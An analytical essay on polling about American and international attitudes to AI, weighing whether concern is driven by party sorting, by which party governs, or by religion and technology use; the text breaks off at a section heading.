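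The poll, which the research firm Public First conducts for Politico, separated Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't. Among the non-MAGA group, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China then developed the technology faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. The non-MAGA group was also more likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates (51%, compared with 42% of MAGA voters).

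NBC's poll, in which 30% of registered voters called themselves MAGA supporters and 45% had voted for Trump, gives a rough idea of how large these groups are. If nearly all the MAGA supporters voted for Trump, they made up about two-thirds of his voters. Applying that proportion to Politico's results would mean that about 46% of all Trump voters put safety first. A supporter of the party-sorting view could say that this division among Trump voters is an early stage of sorting. The voters closest to Trump are the least worried, much as conservative Republicans moved first in Pew's series.

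In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested what almost 6,200 Americans thought of statements about AI by well-known people, with the names removed. The survey combined a national sample with larger samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Toscano and Stone ran it for the Institute for Family Studies, which had already campaigned against preemption, a federal rule overriding state AI laws.

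The most popular statement came from Pope Leo XIV. Sixty percent agreed that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Next came the Republican senator Josh Hawley, with 44% agreeing that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Statements in favor of AI did worse:

- 38% agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that faster scientific progress from AI would greatly improve people's lives.
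- 35% agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the country should help its companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way".
- 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is "a moral obligation", and 31% disagreed.

This ranking exaggerates hostility to AI. The pope's sentence only asks for care, and Altman could probably sign it. Hawley's statement is the only outright attack, and it beat Altman's by just 6 points. The figures are also totals for all voters, so they can't show that the two parties agree.

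Toscano and Stone's experiment on candidates is more useful here. They described a candidate to each respondent, choosing the candidate's party and position on AI at random, and asked whether the position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for that person. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Harris voters disliked preemption and faster permits for power plants serving data centers, while Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral on both. But in the 17 states where Trump did best, Republican-aligned voters turned against Republican candidates who backed preemption. Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people say would change their vote.

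Another of their questions comes closer to loss-of-control risk than most polls do. They found that 69% of voters wanted major fines or penalties for a company whose AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support tended to be higher in the five Republican states than in the country as a whole. But voters could want to punish a company for such a disaster while thinking the disaster very unlikely.

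### Agreement, intensity and trade-offs

The objection to this view is that people with very different concerns can give the same answer to a broad question. In the Wisconsin results, about 86% of the public called AI at least somewhat risky and 75% called it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% must have said both. The 86% includes enthusiasts with a few reservations as well as people who dread the technology. Questions about regulation have the same problem, because people who answer "too little" may want anything from protections for children to a limit on how powerful AI systems can become.

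High totals can also hide a difference in how strongly people in each party feel. In Annenberg's data-center results, the gap between the parties in overall opposition shrank from 18 points to 15, but the gap in *strong* opposition grew from 13 to 18. The strongly opposed share rose from 37% to 54% among Democrats and from 24% to 36% among Republicans. The change in this last gap is within the margin of error, but it matches Politico's polls between January and July, in which support for data centers fell most among Democrats, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026). People with strong feelings are presumably more likely to vote on an issue or attend a public meeting, so politicians may hear from a much more divided public than the totals suggest.

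NBC's poll also found a wide partisan gap. Smith reported that 56% of Democrats had negative feelings about AI, compared with 33% of Republicans, who were just as likely to feel positive as negative. The same voters gave neither party an advantage on AI, so partisans can evidently feel differently about an issue that neither party owns.

Defenders of the cross-party view can answer the objection about intensity by counting only the strongest answers, which also differ little by party. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two levels of risk. In Annenberg's summer survey, 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be "very negative", a gap of 3 points, down from 6 in the spring. The parties differ more in how they feel about AI and data centers than in how much harm they expect from AI. This limits the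 cross-party view, but less than the objection implies.

To answer the objection that it is easy to say one is concerned, proponents of this view rely on questions that make people choose. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats favored caution more than Republicans did. But if the parties are of equal size and independents resemble voters as a whole, at least 60% of Republicans must have chosen caution, even if every Democrat did.

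Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters in March whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Among Republicans, 48% said light regulation was the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats. About a quarter of all voters weren't sure, and neither party had a majority for caution. Still, Republicans were the party more worried about light regulation, even though the question included Trump's main argument for speed, which is competition with China.

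Republican support for caution weakens as the stated downside becomes more definite. Fox's cautious option included no downside, Napolitan's included the possibility that China would take the lead, and Politico's included accepting that China would develop faster. But even with Politico's wording, MAGA voters were evenly split, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans have already taken their president's side.

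## The view that partisans are reacting to who is in power

The partisan gap on Pew's main question shifted most between August 2024 and June 2025, when Trump, who champions AI, returned to the White House. If partisans are reacting to who is in power, his return caused the shift, and a Democratic successor could reverse it.

Partisans may feel better about most things, including AI, when their own party is in power. If so, almost any Democratic president would reverse the gap. Or they may be reacting specifically to Trump's support for AI. In that case the next president's position on AI would matter, and a Democrat who campaigned against AI might leave Democrats as worried as they are now.

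### How partisans rate the economy

The best-known example of partisans reacting to who is in power is how they rate the economy. In a November 2025 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2025) found that 85% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans thought the economy was getting worse. The two parties' views had flipped with the change of president, as YouGov says they commonly do when the White House changes party.

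As with concern about AI, the parties have switched places in their ratings of the economy while the national total has barely moved. In September 2025, Pew Research Center found that 10% of Democrats called the economy excellent or good, far fewer than at any time under Biden, while Republicans gave their most positive ratings since Trump's first term. Among all adults, 74% called conditions only fair or poor, compared with 72% in January 2024.

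Partisans change their ratings of the economy before a new president's policies take effect. Evans (2025), in *U.S. Economic Confidence Ticks Down as Partisans' Views Shift*, reported that the parties' ratings were already moving in a Gallup poll of January 2–15, 2025, when Biden was still president and Trump had only promised tariffs and tax cuts. People who expected those policies to help or hurt could reasonably have changed their forecasts. But Gallup's index also includes ratings of current conditions, which an election two months earlier could hardly have changed much. Some respondents were probably using the question to show support for their party, and some people may answer questions about AI for the same reason.

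Partisans can lose confidence in a president from their own party. Axios' *Even Republicans are souring on Trump's economy* (2026) cites AP-NORC polls in which Republican approval of Trump's handling of the economy fell from about 8 in 10 in February 2026 to about 6 in 10 in May. Republicans' long-run inflation expectations had more than doubled since February 2025. Still, 36% of Republicans said Trump's policies were making them financially better off, compared with 2% of Democrats. Party loyalty has less effect when people can see the drawbacks for themselves, which may also be why Republican opposition to nearby data centers rose in 2026 even though Trump wants them built.

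### Confidence in the government as a regulator

If partisans are reacting to who governs, their answers should change most on questions about the government. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in August 2024, under Biden, and again in February 2026, under Trump, how much confidence they had in the U.S. government to regulate the use of AI effectively. It also asked about confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The table shows the share of each party with "not too much" confidence or none.

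| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Gap, 2024 | Gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% | −16 | +13 |
| Companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% | −1 | +12 |

The gap on the government swung by 29 points, more than twice as much as the gap on companies. The later survey covered 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), so a change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

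The company question is a useful comparison because it comes from the same surveys and also concerns trust in institutions that handle AI. If the 13-point swing on companies reflects a general change in how partisans feel about AI, the change of president added roughly the extra 16 points on the government. The true figure could be higher, because Democrats who see the AI companies as allies of Trump may trust them less for that reason.

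Democrats account for 20 of the 29 points, so they lost confidence about twice as fast as Republicans gained it. Republicans gained confidence under their own president, but from a very low level, and 61% still had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Nationally, Pew Research Center found that only 5% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence, down from 7% in 2024.

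The parties had already reversed positions by March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration. In a survey that month, Pew Research Center found that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54% of Republicans. Distrust was higher among Democrats, at 56% to 38%, a gap of +18. The gap of +13 in February 2026 suggests that the parties then stayed about where they were.

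The levels in the March 2025 survey are not comparable with the others because the wording was different. In that survey, 44% of all adults trusted the United States "a lot" or "some". On the confidence question, the share with at least "some" confidence was 29% in August 2024 and 25% in February 2026. Trust is unlikely to have risen by 15 points and then fallen by 19 within 18 months. Comparing the Republicans' 54% in March 2025 with the 61% who had little or no confidence a year later would therefore suggest a collapse that probably did not happen.

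In the same March survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union (EU) to regulate AI, 18 points more than trusted the United States, so they had not lost faith in AI regulation in general. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU, 21 points fewer than trusted the United States. Some of this difference reflects what each party thinks of Europe, but it shows that people's answers depend largely on who would be regulating.

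### The timing of the change in concern

Concern about AI changed more slowly than trust in the government. A simple version of the who-governs view predicts that the partisan gap stays at one level under each president and jumps when the presidency changes hands. On Pew's main question, the gap averaged −12.5 points in the four polls taken under Biden and +4 in the two taken under Trump, and each poll was within 3.5 points of the average for its president. That is about the margin of error for the gap in one poll, so a single jump describes the series fairly well.

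But the last poll under Biden is above the Biden average and the first under Trump is below the Trump average, as a gradual drift would produce. The gap in concern also grew again in the year to June 2026, though by barely more than its margin of error, while the gap in trust seems to have stopped growing. If the gap in concern stays near +7 in 2027, the jump will look more plausible. If it reaches +12 or more, a gradual drift will look more plausible.

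This view fits the timing of the change in concern among Democrats better than among Republicans. All of the rise in Democratic concern since 2023 came after August 2024, but Republican concern was already falling under Biden. That early four-point drop could be chance, but if it is real, something other than Trump's return started the decline.

The size of the gap is also a problem for the general version of the view. If each party simply felt worse about AI whenever the other side governed, the gap should be about as large under Trump as it was under Biden, with the sign reversed. So far it has averaged +4 instead of +12.5. Either Republicans are slightly more inclined to worry about AI regardless of who is president, or the reaction to Trump is still building.

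The view that partisans react to who is in power can't explain why Democratic concern also rose between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. This doesn't count against the view, because Republican concern rose too, and both parties were probably responding to the technology itself. Democratic concern has risen 25 points since 2021, but 15 of those points came before Trump's return, so a Democratic president might bring it back to about 46% but probably not to 31%.

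If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the who-governs view and the party-sorting view predict very different gaps. On the who-governs view, the gap would be about −12 in mid-2029 if it returned to its average under Biden. On the party-sorting view, it would be +22 if Democratic concern kept rising by five points a year while Republican concern stayed level. Even a small poll could detect the difference.

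### Governing parties in other countries

In most of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in the first half of 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The governing parties included Labour in Britain and Australia, the Workers' Party and its allies in Brazil, Fidesz in Hungary and the Bharatiya Janata Party in India. Because these parties differ so much in ideology, the pattern is hard to attribute to left-wing or right-wing beliefs. It is what one would expect if people trust AI regulation more when the party they support is in office.

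The comparison may exaggerate the effect because Pew counted people who named no party as nonsupporters, along with people who back the opposition. People who support no party may distrust government whoever runs it. If many do, they would widen the difference without reacting to the party in power.

A more serious problem for the who-governs view is that these figures measure trust, while the gap it needs to explain is in concern. Distrust and concern go together. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports that in 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned, with a 35-point difference in Greece. Distrust of the government may make people worry about AI, but people who already worry about AI may also doubt that any government can cope with it.

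Even if distrust does cause worry, it would account for less than half of the rise in Democratic concern. In Britain, 39% of the public were mainly concerned about AI, 46% were equally concerned and excited, and 13% were mainly excited. The shares of these groups that trusted their country to regulate AI were 47%, 63% and 67%. So about 33% of Britons who trusted their country to regulate AI were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of those who didn't. If losing trust caused that whole 16-point difference, and had the same effect on Americans, the 20-point rise in the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government would raise Democratic concern by about 3 points (0.20 × 16). Australian figures, where the link is stronger, give a little over 4 points. The actual rise since August 2024 was 10 points.

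So if the who-governs view is right, a president probably affects concern in other ways too. Democrats may, for example, have come to associate Trump with the technology itself and not just with its regulation. The rough calculation can't rule that out. But that association might last longer than distrust of an administration, because people who have come to see AI as the other side's project won't necessarily change their minds when a new president takes office.

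### Left and right in other countries

If left-wing or right-wing beliefs themselves made people worry about AI, the left and the right should differ in much the same way in every country. Age differences come closer to being that consistent. Poushter and colleagues found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in 18 of the 25 countries they surveyed. They also compared concern by gender, education and internet use, but not by ideology, so the largest recent survey does not include the most direct test of this explanation.

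It does compare left and right on trust in particular regulators, and which side is more trusting depends on the regulator. In 15 countries, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI. The gap was widest in Australia, where 53% of the right and 15% of the left did. In Turkey, the left was more trusting, at 30% compared with 16% of the right. Trust in the EU was often higher on the left. In the Netherlands, 85% of the left and 61% of the right trusted it. In Germany, 43% of people with a favorable view of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view.

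Right-wing Europeans trust the United States more and the EU less on AI regulation, much as American Republicans do, so they don't seem to be generally more or less trusting of AI regulation. Nearly all the interviews took place after Trump returned to office, so it isn't clear whether the right in other countries also trusted the United States more on AI while Biden was president. If it didn't, the effect of the president's party reaches well beyond American voters.

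*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) comes closer to testing ideology itself. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.28. The researchers estimated how support for regulation varied with each characteristic they measured, holding the others constant.

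People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as a low risk. Compared with people in the political center, the left scored 0.09 points higher and the right 0.04 points lower, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Even at the extremes of both margins of error, the left and the right would be less than 0.4 points apart. Education and age mattered about as much as perceived risk.

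The survey also had each person choose one proposal from each of nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. People chose proposals meant to protect their safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. The left and the right also had similar preferences here. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected the left to favor regulation by governments over regulation by technology firms more strongly than the right did, but found little sign of this.

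These results are good evidence against the idea that being on the left makes people everywhere want AI regulated. They are weaker evidence about worry, because the estimates hold perceived risk constant. If people on the left wanted regulation because they saw AI as more dangerous, that effect would appear in the estimate for perceived risk, not the one for ideology.

The model also estimates a single effect of ideology for all seven countries. If the left were keener on regulation in some countries and the right in others, the effects could cancel out and leave a figure near zero. The who-governs view predicts roughly this pattern, with the side out of power more worried in each country. The pooled figure is therefore evidence against ideology having the same effect everywhere, but it doesn't show whether politics is irrelevant to views on AI or has opposite effects in different countries.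 Separate estimates for each country, compared with who governed there, would help answer that.

An earlier German survey measured fear of AI separately from support for regulating it. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when a Social Democrat led the government. They estimated that 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanted legal requirements for AI. About 70% of all respondents at least somewhat agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. That question is closer to loss-of-control risk than most poll questions are.

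Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links two answers only if the link improves its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. By their measure, voting intention explained 13.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements but almost none in fear of uncontrollable AI.

The 13.4% figure makes the link between voting and support for regulation look stronger than it is. Support ranged only from 84%, among nonvoters and others who fitted neither camp, to 94% on the left. With differences that small, voting could account for at most about 3% of the variance in individual answers. The 13.4% probably describes variation in the model's own predictions. The near-zero result for fear is also uncertain, because the network drops weak links and could have missed a small difference between left and right. Still, the German data suggest that even where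 party is linked to support for regulation, it may have little to do with fear of losing control.

South Korea may offer a test of this view before the United States does. Its presidency passed from the conservative People Power Party to the more liberal Democratic Party in June 2025, weeks after Pew finished its interviews. If partisans are reacting to who is in power, asking the same questions again should show that Democratic Party supporters trust their country's regulation of AI more than before and People Power supporters trust it less. Changes in concern would be harder to interpret, because only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, the lowest share of the 25 countries.

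## The view that other identities matter more: religion

On this view, people disagree about AI mostly along lines other than party, so pollsters who sort answers by party miss most of the disagreement. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports results close to this claim. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,330 American adults and measured four attitudes to AI: concern about particular outcomes, support for further development, the balance of benefits and risks, and expected effects on areas such as jobs and education. Identifying as a Republican or a Democrat predicted none of the four. Women were more negative than men on all four, and religious people were more concerned about particular outcomes.

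Religion could plausibly rival party in shaping concern about AI, because most faiths teach something about what sets humans apart, and AI companies now sell machines that talk, advise and console. But the evidence on religion is much thinner than on party. Most of the surveys come from religious organizations, and many of their questions are about the church rather than AI in general.

### General unease

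Palm and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how worried they were about eight outcomes, including realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information about an election, losing a job to AI, treatment by a robot doctor and robots that become conscious. The average answer was 4.45. Respondents also rated how religious they were from 1 to 7, and each step up that scale went with 0.08 points more concern. This estimate compares people with the same party, education, income, sex, race, use of AI tools and views on science and innovation.

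The most religious people scored about 0.5 points above the least religious (6 × 0.08), with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The difference between women and men was 0.27, and between Republicans and Democrats it was 0.04. The religious difference is clearly larger than the party difference, but half a point between the two extremes is not much. Religious people were no more likely to oppose the development of AI or to think its risks outweighed its benefits.

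The comparison may understate the importance of party. Three months later, Pew still found Republicans 9 points more concerned than Democrats. Palm and colleagues may have found no such gap because they compared people with the same views on science and innovation, and party may influence those views.

They also recorded age but left it out of the model. Older Americans think better of religion. In a Gallup poll (2026), 75% of people aged 55 and over answered positively about its influence on society, compared with 49% of people under 35. If older people worry more about AI, leaving out age exaggerates the effect of religiosity. If younger people worry more, as the Wisconsin survey found in 2025, the true effect is larger than 0.08.

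Barna, a firm that studies American Christianity, surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. The table combines results from Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* and *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026).

| Answer | All adults | Practicing Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 72% |
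| AI is making the world better | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| AI is improving my life | 53% | 66% | 59% |
| Concerned that AI will misinterpret scripture | 74% | 83% | 94% |

Practicing Christians were no more likely than others to call AI a threat, and they were more likely to see good in it. They were also the most likely to see both high opportunity and high risk. Barna put 19% of them in that group, compared with 10% of nonpracticing Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Pew's main question, which has people weigh concern against excitement, would not show this kind of difference.

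Age may explain some of it. Similar shares of Millennials (20%) and Generation Z (18%) fell into the same group, but only 2% of baby boomers did. Barna acknowledges that age may matter as much as faith.

An earlier survey found religious people less hopeful about AI than others. The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (2024) describes an American Bible Society poll of 2,506 adults in January 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with a statement of optimism about AI was 2.8 among all adults and 2.5 among people most engaged with the Bible. So the more religious group appeared less optimistic than others in early 2024 but more optimistic in late 2025. The two surveys asked different questions and defined religious people differently, but political party could also have produced the reversal.

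### Why party has to be held constant

Religious Americans are disproportionately Republican. Catholic World Report's *Pew report details how Americans feel about religion's influence on government* reports a 2026 Pew survey in which 75% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats took a positive view of religion's influence on American life.

Suppose that religion has no effect on concern about AI and that the parties are equal in size. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were mostly concerned. Since 75% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats view religion positively, 55% of people with a positive view of religion would have been mostly concerned, compared with 50% of everyone else. With the 2026 figures (49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats), the results are 51% and 54%. Religious people would have gone from 5 points more concerned than others to 3 points less, only because concern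 changed within each party.

Party is unlikely to explain all of what Barna found. If practicing Christians make up a quarter of adults, about 50% of everyone else thought AI was making the world better, 12 points lower than the share among practicing Christians. For party alone to explain that difference, Republicans would have to be about 55 points more likely than Democrats to say so, assuming practicing Christians lean Republican as much as the people in Pew's survey who view religion positively. None of the party gaps on general questions about AI is that wide. Still, Barna's published comparisons don't hold party or age constant, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to faith.

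### Objections to machines that imitate persons

The link between religion and views on AI seems clearer for AI systems that would have experiences of their own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about these systems. Among the public, more religious people were more likely to want governments to regulate such systems now and to ban them. This held among people of the same age, gender, left-right position and frequency of AI use.

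People further to the right were less likely to want regulation. Since religion and conservatism have opposite associations with support for regulation, a survey that ignored politics would probably understate the effect of religion. Religious belief evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same policy, because among the AI researchers, the more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage the development of such systems.

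This study controlled for age and politics but not education, while Palm and colleagues controlled for education and party but not age. Some association with religion remained in both studies. Because they measured different attitudes, neither study can make up for the control missing from the other.

Surveys of churchgoers focus more on AI's effect on religion. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity* reports that 61% of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers surveyed in September 2025 were concerned about AI's influence on their religion. The survey, Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found more concern among people with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among other churchgoers (55%), and more among Baptists (62%) than among Methodists (48%). But someone can worry about AI-written sermons without worrying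 much about AI in hospitals or weapons.

Christianity Today (2026) reports that 58% of evangelical pastors and 51% of mainline Protestant pastors raised the concern about AI in preaching that God shares his word through people and AI is not a person. But their biggest worries were about whether the information was trustworthy. Mainline pastors were more worried than evangelicals about plagiarism, which has no obvious connection to beliefs about the soul.

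Ordinary believers are less consistent. In Barna's survey, 65% of practicing Christians were concerned that AI would begin to act as a replacement for God, and 72% that it would replace pastors. Yet 48% said they would trust AI with their own spiritual growth, compared with 12% of pastors. Fewer people probably do so in practice. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) reports an August 2026 poll of 1,011 adults, which found that only 11% of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from it and that nearly 7 in 10 said they never would.

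A person also doesn't need to be devout to object to AI in religion. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) cites a Pew survey in which 73% of Americans wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

These surveys contain almost nothing about loss-of-control risk. A Christian who told Barna that AI was "a threat" could have meant a threat to jobs, truth or the church. The closest item in the survey by Palm and colleagues is about robots becoming conscious, but whether a robot is conscious doesn't determine whether humans can control it. It is still unclear whether religious people worry more about AI systems that humans can't control.

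### What might connect religion with worry about AI

Belief in a soul, or in a unique human dignity, would explain why religious people want to ban machines with inner experience. Someone who thinks that only God can create a being with a soul could see such a machine as either a fake or an intrusion on God's role. This explanation is a conjecture, because a general measure of religiosity also reflects churchgoing, family life and respect for tradition, and any of these could produce the same result.

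Thinking about God can also make people more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems, according to a 2023 study by Karataş and Cutright that Palm and colleagues cite. Studies of students also conflict. Kozak and Fel (2024), whom Palm and colleagues also cite, found that strongly religious students in Poland were more prone to fear AI. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, associates greater religiosity with greater trust in AI. Fear and trust aren't strict opposites, as Barna's results show, but a theory about the soul has to account for both findings.

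Palm and colleagues measured trust in science more directly, by asking people whether science overcomes almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. People who gave the most optimistic answer scored about 1 point lower on concern than people who gave the most pessimistic one, twice the difference between the least and most religious. If religious people are more pessimistic about science, that may explain some of their worry about AI. It can't explain all of it, because the effect of religiosity remained when they compared people who gave the same answer about science.

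Cause and effect may also run the other way. According to Palm and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues (2023) used data from 68 countries to argue that exposure to automation can weaken religious belief. People who work with AI may become both less religious and less worried about it. Controlling for use of AI tools only partly solves this problem, because people also encounter automation at work without using a chatbot.

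Expectations about the end of the world might affect concern about AI, but this is a guess, and it isn't clear whether they would raise or lower it. A Christian who believes that God will end history may doubt that a computer could do it first, or may take powerful AI as a sign that the end is near. Believing in the end times doesn't rule out using AI. Brent Hill, a conservative Christian whom NPR interviewed, asked AI to lay out various Christian views of the end times and then checked its answers against the Bible.

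Religious people may also worry about AI because they care particularly about family and work, though many people who are not devout share these concerns. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, 38% of parents worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, compared with 26% who worried about passing on their religious practice. Testing this explanation would require comparing religious and secular parents of the same party, but the published results compare parents only by party.

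### Religious leaders and their followers

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a central theme of his papacy. His first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, came out on May 25, 2026, under the title *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). In it, Leo warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, concentrating power and turning people into data points, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). He signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter on labor and industry.

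The encyclical calls on the world to "disarm" AI. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) explains that this means freeing the technology from military and economic interests, placing AI companies under stricter national and international rules, and giving ordinary people a say in its development. Leo's objections therefore concern power and work as much as the soul, and a secular critic of the industry could accept most of them.

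The Southern Baptist Convention, a large evangelical denomination, has been more concerned with how Christians use AI. Beliefnet reports that the convention has released two guidebooks, one on ministry and one on evangelical principles. RaShan Frost, the research director of its ethics commission, warned against pastors' growing use of AI to streamline sermon preparation. Following that advice doesn't require a view on federal regulation.

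So far, there is little sign that church members are as alarmed about AI as their leaders. In Barna's surveys, pastors were 15 points more likely than practicing Christians to call AI a threat. The comparison is imperfect because the pastors were all Protestant and the practicing Christians may not have been. But if congregations were simply taking their opinions from their pastors, the difference should be smaller.

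It is unknown whether the encyclical changed Catholics' minds about AI. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) presents a survey as evidence that many Catholics already agreed with Leo that AI should serve people rather than replace them. ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, conducted the survey in March, two months before the encyclical appeared, so it provides a rough baseline but can't show whether views changed afterward.

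Polls taken just after the release measured the pope's popularity instead. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports that the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavorable view of him rose from 6% in August 2025 to 22% in the week after the encyclical. Among Catholic Democrats, it rose from 2% to 5%. His public quarrel with Trump over the war in Iran is a more likely cause than AI, since the quarrel began in April and interviewing started the day after the encyclical came out.

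The quarrel still matters for AI because Catholics who side with Trump may now discount what Leo says on other subjects. But 72% of Catholic Republicans still viewed Leo favorably. J.D. Vance, the Catholic vice president, said what he had seen of the encyclical sounded "very profound", according to Beecher Local's *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026).

National polls on AI can't settle the matter either. In Pew's yearly series, the share of Americans who were mostly concerned rose by only 2 points in the year to late June 2026, a month after the encyclical. Catholics made up about 19% of respondents in Pew's survey on the pope. If the encyclical had raised concern among Catholics by 10 points and affected nobody else, the national figure would have risen by about 2 points. That matches the actual rise, but chance alone could also explain it.

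Pew could narrow this down with interviews it has already done, because it knows its panel members' religion. If Catholics were 19% of respondents in both years, comparing their answers would reveal any change larger than about 5 or 6 points. Splitting them by party would also show whether Catholic Republicans had moved with their church or their party, but only if the change was even larger.

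## The view that other identities matter more: technology and occupation

Technology and work can shape how people see themselves as much as religion does. A software developer may take a warning about AI as an attack on a trade she loves, while an illustrator may feel that reassurance about AI shows contempt for his work. Pollsters have better data on these identities than on religion, partly because some surveys report answers by both AI use and party. But researchers measure closeness to technology in several ways, and a person can score high on one measure and low on another.

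### Enjoying, using and understanding technology

Franke, Attig and Wessel, in *A personal resource for technology interaction*, measure technology affinity with a questionnaire, the Affinity for Technology Interaction scale. People rate nine statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 6 (complete agreement), including, roughly, that they like trying out the functions of new systems and that they try to understand exactly how a system works. Agreeing with three of the statements indicates low affinity, for example that it is enough for a system to work, whatever the reason, so researchers reverse those ratings before averaging. In studies with more than 1,500 participants, people with higher scores were also more enthusiastic about technology, used it more and reported more success in solving technical problems.

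The scale doesn't measure what people think technology will do to the world. Someone who takes gadgets apart for fun could get the top score and still expect advanced AI to do great harm. Affinity for technology also differs from use, since an office worker whose employer requires them to use a chatbot may use it daily without enjoying it.

Growing use of AI tools has not obviously reassured people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 27% of adults said they never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, but the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Quinnipiac changed its list of uses between the two polls, so the fall in non-use may be partly an artifact. Self-rated knowledge changed little over the same year, with 45% of adults saying they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% in the earlier poll.

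*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were typically more open to using AI. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. Their openness was not explained by a belief that AI was more capable, more ethical or less of a threat to humanity. Openness to using AI is therefore a poor measure of lack of concern about it, and teaching people how AI works could make them less keen on it without changing how dangerous they think it is.

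### Whether use reduces worry

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country. Using AI could be the reason. Someone who relies on a chatbot for letters and recipes has seen it help, and has probably also seen it fail in ways that make it look less menacing. But worry could just as easily keep people from using AI.

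The center's repeat interviews contain a hint of the second process. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Among these non-users, the share expecting harm rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. We would expect this pattern if worried people were giving up AI. If about 80% of the additional non-users expected harm, adding them to the group would be enough to explain the rise among non-users. However, both changes are within the margin of error. A better test would check whether the people who expected harm in the spring were the ones who had stopped using AI by the summer.

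Young adults' opinions fit poorly with the idea that using AI makes people comfortable with it. In the summer survey, only 15% of people under 30 were non-users, compared with 34% of those 65 and over. If use alone determined opinion, about 38% of the younger group and 42% of the older group would have expected AI to harm the country. In fact, 47% of the younger group and 30% of the older group did.

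### AI experts and the public

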